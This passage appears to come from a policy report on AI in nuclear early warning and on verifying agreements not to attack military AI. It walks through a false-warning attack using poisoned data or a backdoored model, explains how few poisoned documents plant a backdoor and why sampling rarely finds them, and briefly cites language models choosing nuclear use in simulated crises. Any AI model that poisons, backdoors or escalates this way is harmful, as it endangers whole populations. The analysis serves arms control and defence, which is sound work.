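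Nothing binding has replaced New START. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the US and Russia talked. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

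On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Reagan and Gorbachev used in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

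The limits, data exchanges and inspections therefore ended together with the promise not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means. *After New START* (2026) points out that the United States must now rely mainly on these means to assess Russian forces. It has become more dependent on them just as Russia's treaty promise has lapsed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues that, beyond its use in verification, the promise gave each government confidence that the other was not attacking its early-warning systems. Without the promise, analysts who notice interference with a warning satellite could suspect that an attack is under way.

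### A false warning, step by step

Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to learn of an attack and give orders. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars pick up the missile minutes later. Officers compare the satellite and radar data and tell their leaders what they think is happening.

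AI could help distinguish a missile launch from a fire, combine satellite and radar data, or summarise the result for officers. It could also track the other side's mobile missiles before any launch. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) lists early warning among AI's potential uses, but does not describe systems already in service.

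The documented military uses of AI are mostly in conventional war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how American and Israeli forces used AI to analyse targets in Iran, where the United States struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. It also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of restraint, though a secret nuclear project would be unlikely to appear in a published request.

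False data has already caused a nuclear alarm with no AI or attacker involved. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alarm.

An attack on a warning AI might go like this:

1. The attacker alters the sensor data or sets off a backdoor, and the model labels harmless heat as a missile launch.
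2. Officers look for confirmation from radar. For the first few minutes an empty radar screen proves little, because a real missile would not yet be visible. If the same model also processes the radar data, the second check may repeat the first error.
3. Leaders have perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to verify the attack and choose a response, by AI Frontiers' estimate. Gliding hypersonic weapons, which sensors detect later, could cut that to less than ten.
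4. The officers' checks use up some of those minutes. Leaders then have less time to question the warning, and people under stress tend to stick with the first idea they hear.

A missed warning also leaves leaders less time to respond. If the model classifies a real launch as a false alarm, they may learn of the attack only when radar detects the missiles or the first one lands. Fear of a missed warning could be dangerous even without a launch, because a government that suspects its warning AI has been compromised might prepare to fire sooner and on weaker evidence.

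A state planning a first strike would benefit if its rival's warning system missed the attack, but it would have little reason to convince that rival that missiles were coming. A third party might fake such a warning if it wanted two enemies to fight. An attacker could also cause repeated false alarms so that officers learned to ignore the system. These are conjectures, and there is no publicly known case of anyone fooling an AI used for nuclear warning.

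The attacker may not need to reach the warning centre. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, includes conventional intelligence and decision-support systems in the risk. He argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the greatest dangers may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. For example, a poisoned model for tracking vehicles could falsely show that a rival's mobile missiles had left their bases. Officers who then saw an ambiguous heat signal would be more likely to believe it was a launch.

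### Why spying can look like preparation for a first strike

Nuclear powers have good reason to spy on one another's warning systems, because they want to know what their rivals can detect and how quickly they would react. But hackers who can read the data in a warning network may also be able to change it, and whoever discovers them can't tell whether they intended to read the data or change it.

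AI makes it even harder to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Someone who steals a warning model's weights may only be spying, but the victim would have to assume that the thief could now fool the model and that the warning system might fail when needed. Poisoned training data is more alarming, since no one would corrupt a model just to learn how it works.

The response to an intruder also depends on when officials discover the intrusion. In a quiet year, they would probably treat the intruder as a spy, expel some diplomats and rebuild the network. During a crisis over Taiwan, they could take the same intrusion for the first stage of an attack, even though it may have begun years earlier and have no connection with the crisis. Waiting for an investigation would then seem risky.

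American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, so an enemy in a conventional war might attack them only to protect its conventional missiles. The United States could still interpret this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. Its 2018 nuclear posture review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response.

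### Two Cold War agreements that come close

A US–Soviet agreement of 1971 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. This duty would apply to the misled warning centre if officers noticed the tampering, but it would be of little use if they believed the AI's output. The agreement does not forbid the interference itself.

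The other agreement, signed in 1989, does restrict interference with command networks. Its text, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), defines interference as hampering, interrupting or limiting the systems that transmit signals and information for controlling forces. A flood of traffic that cut off a missile base would fit this definition, but false data sent through a working network might not.

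The 1989 agreement also covers only forces operating close to each other in peacetime, which excludes hackers working from thousands of kilometres away. The interference must be capable of harming people or damaging equipment, and the definition of equipment excludes spacecraft. Officials said at the time that the agreement dealt only with unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* nevertheless suggests the interference clause as a model for preventing cyber incidents.

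Both agreements were in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. China is not a party to either.

### Statements on human control

Recent diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has focused on keeping humans in charge. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

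France, the United Kingdom and the United States had gone further in a 2022 working paper, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include early warning, which the Biden–Xi statement does not mention. The United States put the same language in a draft of its 2023 political declaration on military AI but removed it before the launch. Su and colleagues report that consultations with allies had shown a need for "much more discussion".

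After the Shenzhen talks in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China's account, AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it is not confined to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

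The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. Several of them had already endorsed human control elsewhere, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean supporting letting AI decide.

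The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, although General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The preamble lists "exploitation or intrusion" among the weaknesses that could make AI give misleading outputs with catastrophic results. But the operative paragraphs, which contain its requests, do not ask states to refrain from exploiting or intruding into anyone's AI.

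The misled warning centre could therefore comply with all these statements, because humans still receive the warning, judge it and order the response. The attacker has not broken the statements either, because they restrict only how a state uses its own AI. The 2022 wording would at least give officers a reason to check the model's output, but even careful checks could fail to reveal the deception.

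### Whether any state would let AI decide

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand launch decisions to a machine. Leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to make it. A US defence law for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. On this view, Biden and Xi easily agreed on human control because neither had ever considered giving it up.

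Governments also have reason to hold back because rivals might steer the AI by feeding it misleading inputs. AI Frontiers notes that engineers have struggled to provide assurance against this. The article also dismisses much of the alarm over experiments such as one at King's College London, in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Such experiments put a model in a position that no leader is likely to give it.

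This argument is persuasive about launch authority but less reassuring about warning and advice. A president who would never let a model order a strike might still believe a report that a model helped to write, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan worries about such automation bias, or undue confidence in machine outputs. AI Frontiers also predicts that the danger will come from humans who miscalculate or have too little time.

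Su and colleagues want governments to limit the extent and type of AI in nuclear systems, in addition to keeping a human in the loop. A state could, for instance, keep AI out of the assessment of missile launches, or require that data from one set of sensors reach officers without passing through any AI model. The first option would leave an attacker no AI to fool at that stage, but officers would lose any speed and accuracy it offered. The second would keep the AI and make a false warning easier to catch, as long as officers had time to check the AI's output against the direct sensor data.

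## Verification built into AI systems

Built-in verification means checks inside the chips, software or data pipeline of an AI system. Proposals for it often fail to distinguish between detecting tampering with one's own AI and confirming that a rival is keeping a mutual promise not to tamper. An army that relies on a targeting model can look for tampering by examining its own data and computers as closely as it likes. A government checking a rival's promise would need evidence about what the rival's intelligence services do in secret.

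Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on training large models, so its conclusions apply only partly to a ban on tampering.

### Fingerprints, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make another file that matches. To protect a dataset, a developer fingerprints every image on collection, stores the list where intruders can't alter it, and recalculates the fingerprints just before training to check that they match. The developer can also fingerprint the finished weights, so that a drone can check its model before loading it.

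A fingerprint match proves only that nothing has changed since the developer made the list. Planted images that were already in the collection will match too, and a model with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint.

Signed records add information about where data came from. The photographer, the labelling company and the dataset's host could each use a secret key to sign a statement listing the images' fingerprints and describing their own work. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public keys. As with the ICRC's digital emblem, a valid signature does not prove that the signer was honest, and someone who steals a key can sign too.

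These records are most useful after someone finds a planted image. The developer can then remove everything else from the same account and identify the models trained on it, though those models will still need retraining. Signed records are much less useful for web text, because few pages carry signatures and a developer who accepted only signed pages would have little to train on.

Attestation extends the checks to the computer that does the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its internal software carries the manufacturer's signature, then issues a signed report on its state for another processor to verify. With further development, such reports could show that a training run did not use a forbidden dataset,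 without revealing the data it did use. The H100's protection did not cover work spread across many chips, which is how large models are trained, but Nvidia planned to add that in a later generation.

Developers could also prove how they trained a model. They would save copies of the weights at intervals and record the data used between one copy and the next. A checker would repeat a few of these stretches of training and see whether each led to the next saved copy. In the sabotaged training run, the company might have learned from this check that its weights did not come from the code it thought it was running. But the check would not detect poisoned data if the training itself ran as planned.

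The table applies these checks to several attacks, assuming that the attacker can't alter the stored fingerprints or steal the keys.

| What the attacker does | Would the checks reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Plants images before the developer collects the dataset | No, because the fingerprints include the planted images |
| Replaces images after the developer has fingerprinted them | Yes |
| Alters the code or data of a training run | Yes, if the developer fingerprinted both |
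| Installs a backdoored model on a drone | Yes, if the drone checks the weights before loading them |
| Copies the weights | No, because the original does not change |
| Paints a truck or imitates a medical convoy | No, because the model itself is intact |
| Alters satellite data on its way to a warning centre | Yes, if the satellite signs its data |

### Searching for poison with a random sample

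Someone has to look at the data itself to find poison that was there from the start. Reading a whole web-scale collection is impractical, so an inspector might check a random sample. Suppose *k* of the *N* documents are poisoned. Each random pick misses the poison with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so a sample of *n* documents contains at least one poisoned document with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*.

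In the experiment with gibberish backdoors, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor. If a collection of 100 million documents contained that many, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of including at least one. A sample of 100,000 would have a 22% chance, and a 95% chance would require about 1.2 million documents. Reading those at a minute each would take one person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

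To be 95% confident of finding at least one poisoned document, an inspector must sample roughly 3/*k* of the collection, where *k* is the number of poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, that share is about 1.2%, whatever the collection's size. If an attacker needs only half as many poisoned documents, the inspector must sample about twice the share.

The inspector must also recognise a poisoned document. A plausible sentence that slightly favours one company is harder to notice than gibberish. If the inspector recognises only one poisoned document in ten, the sample has to grow to about 12 million documents. Software could read them, but someone would have to specify what it should look for.

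Sampling is more practical for a smaller image collection. If an intelligence service plants 300 mislabelled pictures among three million, a sample of 30,000 will probably include about three of them. But if 1% of the other labels are wrong by accident, the sample will also contain about 300 of those. The inspector may see all three planted pictures and have no reason to single them out. Signed records could help the inspector focus on pictures from unknown or recently created accounts.

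### When the chip's owner is the suspect

An army checking its own model wants accurate results and is mainly guarding against outsiders. In an agreement between rivals, the owner of the chips may be the one cheating, and a government with physical access to the chips can employ specialists to open and alter them. A check that is good enough for a company's internal security may therefore be too weak for a treaty.

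This difference affects the ratings in Ansari's study, which sorts 20 hardware-based mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists eight of them.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Finding large computing sites by their power use | Deployable now |
| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| Locating chips by how quickly they answer signals | Near-term |
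| Attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Needs research and development |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Counting computations on the chip itself | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only when several governments approve | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A project that started in spring 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanism.

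Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* because they consider devices outside the chip, such as monitors attached to network cables. They think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so two governments could build them together or test them for hidden functions. A complete system for checking data centres would still take a few years.

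Ansari argues that treaty hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. Altering thousands of chips one at a time would be too slow and expensive, even for a state. A more serious danger is a flaw that a state introduces during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

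### How inspectors told two missiles apart

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good example of how to verify a rival's compliance when the banned item is a physical object. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which included the Soviet SS-20 but not the longer-range SS-25. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister could conceal an SS-20.

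Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The inspection history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* is more precise. The missiles had similar first stages and canisters, but the SS-25 also had a third stage, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer.

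The two missiles also carried different numbers of warheads, three on the SS-20 and one on the SS-25, and inspectors could detect the difference by measuring neutrons from outside the canister. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type in 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. If a later reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened.

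American inspectors watched the gates of the factory in Votkinsk around the clock but could not go inside. They weighed and scanned large rail cars as they left, and could look inside eight canisters a year. If the factory had shipped 100 missiles in a year and ten of them had been SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 58% chance of revealing at least one, even without the scans. The search for poisoned documents uses the same kind of sampling, except that an inspector who opens a canister can tell which missile is inside.

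Fujimoto and Benz argue that such methods work because trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, and that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal numbers do, but their methods are not yet conclusive enough to settle a dispute between governments. Two governments could agree on a model's exact fingerprint and still disagree about whether it contains a backdoor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but would have no comparable way to measure an AI system's capabilities.

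### Proving that no covert act took place

A promise not to poison a rival's data would be much harder to verify than the missile ban. An intelligence officer in any country could break it with a laptop and a few hundred images. Inspectors would have no factory to watch, and the forbidden upload would look like millions of harmless ones.

Harack and colleagues explain that a state can easily prove it has a capability, by demonstrating it, but can hardly ever prove that it lacks one. They describe three ways to reduce the doubt, none of which helps much with poisoning:

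- Inspectors can check the sites and activities that a state declares. No intelligence service would declare a covert operation.
- Governments can look for omissions using satellites and other national technical means, spies and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes such methods in a catalogue of 28 mechanisms. A whistleblower could reveal a poisoning operation, but a satellite could not.
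- Inspectors can account for a scarce resource. If nearly all of a country's advanced chips are busy with declared work, few are left for a secret project. Writing 250 documents takes almost no computing power.

Even large secret computing projects could become hard to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As the computing power needed to violate a limit on AI training falls, they expect finding hidden computers to become unmanageable before the other two enforcement tasks, monitoring known sites and tracking new chips.

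Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't make robust agreements on the creation of cyberweapons, because states can develop and stockpile these weapons in secret. Poisoned data is at least as easy to hide as a cyberweapon.

The victim's own checks provide little evidence of whether the rival kept its promise. If the victim finds nothing, the rival may have kept its promise, tried and failed, or hidden the poisoned data well. If the victim finds a planted image, it still has to establish who planted it.

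The history of nuclear inspections is more encouraging for agreements on large-scale AI training than for agreements on covert poisoning. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans. Weaker early systems did fail, most notably at nuclear sites that states had not declared. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then made the inspections much stronger. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, treaties on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. Covert poisoning is more like the undeclared sites, except that inspectors would have no building to find.

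States could more easily verify promises about their own AI systems than promises not to attack those of other states. One of Baker's examples is a rule that developers must train large models for autonomous weapons to resist deceptive inputs. A state could show records of that training as evidence that it had complied, but it would have no comparable record to show that it had not poisoned another state's models.

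Arms control agreements can exist without verification. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments might take the same view of poisoned image collections, but probably not of interference with nuclear warning systems.

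How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) likewise argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

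Daley thinks verification should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, because it cannot prove that nobody is cheating. For data poisoning, detecting it would depend mostly on the potential victim, who controls the data and can check it before training.

### Inspections that show a rival where to strike

Inspections meant to reassure a rival can also help an attacker. To show that a data centre complies with a limit, its owner might have to reveal where it is, how its chips are connected and which parts serve the military. A rival could use this information to decide what to bomb or hack. Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings in 2026 show that data centres are already targets. Inspecting a targeting model is even riskier, because access to its weights would help a rival prepare an evasion attack.

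Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off. They cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they could do so partly because each also had missile submarines that the other could not easily find. A country whose military AI depended on a few large data centres would have no hidden backup of this kind.

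Daley describes how the trade-off can reinforce itself. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because software that is good at detecting violations is also good at extracting secrets. Its analysis of a series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. A government must also consider what a rival could learn by using future AI to analyze data handed over today.

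#### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a way for a government to check a rival's computing without seeing its files:

1. The rival's data centre produces fingerprints of its code, data and weights as it works.
2. The two governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, and both inspect its hardware.
3. The rival sends its files there in encrypted form, and the centre checks that they match the fingerprints.
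4. The other government supplies secret tests, which the centre runs on the files.
5. Both governments receive only the results, such as whether a training run stayed within the agreed limit.

This would reveal far less than an ordinary inspection, but the neutral centre would hold some of the most valuable files in the world. Harack and colleagues want more research on whether the necessary hardware could resist extremely sophisticated cyberattacks. Testing a model also means querying it, and queries can be enough to prepare an evasion attack, so the governments would have to limit the number and type of tests on a military model.

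#### Hidden locations and filtered information

Harack and colleagues suggest protecting data centres from physical strikes by putting them in containers that a state can move to undisclosed places. Sealed equipment would continue to monitor the chips, so inspectors would know what the chips were doing without knowing their location. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from secret military equipment, so that a later inspection would expose less.

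Remote monitoring reduces the need for on-site inspections. The Alva Myrdal Centre found that international institutions use it eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly. The Centre suggests continuous remote monitoring for AI, with on-site inspections as a backup. But a rival could still draw conclusions from the data.

Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing each check so that evidence of compliance can be separated from other information. The inspected state should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Experts should also test how much a rival could learn by repeating a check or combining its results with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture that this would work for large AI data centres against a hostile state.

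Daley also recommends that experts from rival countries test the methods together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades. For AI, Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

#### Weapons in the field

These answers are designed mainly for data centres and would be much harder to apply to weapons. Harack and colleagues estimate that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

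*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests attaching secure devices to the chips in drones so that an army could prove which limits it had programmed into the drones. For example, an army could show a rival that its drones would hold fire on medical vehicles, but the rival might then try to imitate such a vehicle. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the idea "still quite speculative" and warns that an army could stop the verification at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop verifying when the other did.

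## Proposed norms against attacks on AI and confidence-building measures

Inspectors are unlikely to be able to confirm that a rival's intelligence service has planted no poisoned data, so most proposals for restraint rely on weaker measures than verification. Some are for government pledges not to attack certain AI systems. Others are for confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

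A commitment not to attack AI systems is worth more if other states would notice a violation. A missile strike on a protected data centre would be obvious within minutes, whereas a poisoned dataset might stay hidden for years.

### Carrying the cyber norms over to military AI

*Implications of Adversarial AI on Strategic Stability* (RAND Europe, 2026) compared five illustrative attacks with existing rules and found that such attacks risk falling between the cyber, nuclear and conventional regimes. It recommends international norms on how states should behave when they deploy, compromise or target "different AI systems" used in defence. The distinction between systems matters because states might agree to spare a missile-warning model but are unlikely to agree to spare an enemy's drones.

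The UN's eleven cyber norms are an obvious starting point. *From Cyberspace to AI*, a UNIDIR study (Lopez Conte, 2026), draws on the cyber talks for lessons about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building in future discussions of military AI. Some of the norms would need little change, but others would conflict with military secrecy. The table shows how five of the norms might be adapted.

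| Cyber norm | Possible version for military AI | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Consider all the evidence about an incident | Rule out a malfunction before calling a failure an attack | A government makes an accusation it can't support |
| (k) Leave other states' computer emergency teams alone | Leave the teams that investigate AI failures alone | The team finds intruders in its own network |
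| (f) Do not damage critical infrastructure | Do not sabotage models that also serve the public | A service fails, though it may look like an accident |
| (i) Prevent harmful hidden functions | Do not plant backdoors in public datasets or models | Probably only through luck or a whistleblower |
| (j) Report vulnerabilities | Tell a rival about flaws in its military AI | It wouldn't, since nobody knows what a state keeps secret |

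Norm (b) transfers best to AI systems because they often fail without being attacked, and RAND Europe warns that the difficulty of telling attacks from malfunctions could cause escalation. Norm (j) is the hardest to apply because no army will help an enemy repair its drones. A narrower version might be possible for flaws that endanger civilians, such as one that makes a weapon mistake ambulances for troop carriers.

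The version of norm (i) in the table would cover only public datasets and models, so an intelligence service could still infiltrate a military contractor. This narrow scope makes the norm easier to accept, and countries whose armies rely heavily on open data would benefit most. The norm would forbid poisoning the dataset in the second example attack, but the rival would still struggle to prove who uploaded the images.

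States might negotiate such norms in the UN talks on military AI, which began with informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury think these talks could lead to a single forum on military AI, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make norms together to hinder this.

### Pledges to stay out of nuclear command systems

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that nuclear powers agree not to hack one another's nuclear command systems. The case for this pledge is stronger than for most restraints on spying, because a state that causes a false missile warning may itself be struck in response.

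The pledge could forbid only tampering, or it could forbid any entry. A ban on tampering would let spies keep reading a rival's data, but officials who found hackers in a warning network would still have to guess what the hackers meant to do. A ban on entry would be much clearer because any intrusion would breach it, whatever its purpose, but each government would have to give up intelligence it values and trust its rivals to do the same.

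A ban on entry would also miss some attacks on AI. Contractors may train a warning model on their own computers, using data from many suppliers, and an attacker could poison that data without touching the command network. To cover such attacks, governments would have to extend the pledge to the data, software and suppliers the network depends on, but they would be reluctant to tell a rival who those suppliers are. They could instead promise not to corrupt anything they know to be intended for nuclear command, although a saboteur could then claim ignorance.

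Missile-warning satellites also detect conventional missiles, so a state fighting a conventional war might not want to spare them. A pledge to spare them only in peacetime would avoid this problem but would lapse in war, when a false warning would be most dangerous.

Only the victim would probably know of a breach, and it might not want to reveal that its warning system was vulnerable. It could complain privately, which is one reason to set up a secure channel beforehand.

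### A list of data centres to spare

India and Pakistan have a non-attack pledge that has lasted more than three decades. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each promised not to directly or indirectly undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

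The two countries first exchanged lists in 1992, and each reportedly left out an enrichment plant. The agreement has no inspections to catch such omissions. The exchange has nevertheless continued through several crises, and took place again on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the two countries bombed each other for four days.

The agreement requires little of either side, because radioactive fallout from an attack could drift back over the attacker's border, the sites are few and cannot move, and a list of their coordinates reveals nothing about the work inside. Data centres differ in nearly all these respects.

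In a list of AI sites, the choice of sites would be more sensitive than their locations, since satellites can already find most large data centres. If a government listed forty of its forty-five largest data centres as civilian, its rival would scrutinise the other five, and if it listed all forty-five, the rival would suspect it of protecting military computing. Listing the modest buildings on which hospitals depend would also show an unscrupulous enemy where to do the most harm.

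A yearly list would soon be out of date, because an army can move its software into a data centre in minutes. The host state would therefore have to promise to allow no military work at the listed sites. IHL already provides a model in Article 60 of Additional Protocol I, which allows parties to a conflict to agree on demilitarised zones, even in peacetime, on conditions that include ending all activity there linked to the military effort.

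A strike on a listed site would be easy to see, though a state might deny responsibility. Secret military use of the site would be much harder to detect, so a pledge would also need a procedure for handling suspected violations. This could follow the rule for hospitals, which lose their protection if used for acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning, usually with a reasonable time to comply. Under a similar rule for listed data centres, the enemy would have to demand the removal of military software before bombing the building. Attackers would dislike this because the army could restart the software elsewhere, but civilian data in the data centre, such as hospital records, would survive.

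A promise between Iran and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would not have been enough to protect Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Iran complained that American forces used them, so the United States would have had to promise not to, and Amazon would have had to help enforce that promise. A workable pledge might start with a few sites that host only health records and emergency services, where governments would lose little by barring military use.

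### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). At the summit a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

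*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American one refers to "SI incidents", because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident, which matters more than the difference in names. An incident could be an AI system malfunctioning, a criminal using AI to attack a bank, or a state poisoning another state's model. Officials might be eager to report the first two but say nothing about the third.

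The political scientist Erica Lonergan argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that these arrangements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They are meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making each side more transparent to the other. They don't limit what either country may develop or change the balance of AI power between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement.

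This is a fair description, so either government could sabotage the other's training run and then use the channel without breaking the September agreement. The channel could still help the victim avoid blaming the wrong country.

Some Americans want more ambitious agreements with China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for safety agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes that the two governments define red lines on subjects including model theft and AI-enabled cyber operations. Brookings considers both ideas too ambitious for the next phase. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would begin with misuse by non-state actors. That is probably the easiest subject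 to agree on, but it does not address what the two states may do to each other's AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. No written statement released after the talks included the promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Both promises were about how each country uses its own AI and did not commit either country to refrain from attacking the other's.

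#### Getting the other side to answer

A communication channel between militaries does not help if one side will not answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, lists several explanations. Chinese officers may have thought that such calls encouraged American forces to take more risks, or no official may have wanted to bring the leadership bad news.

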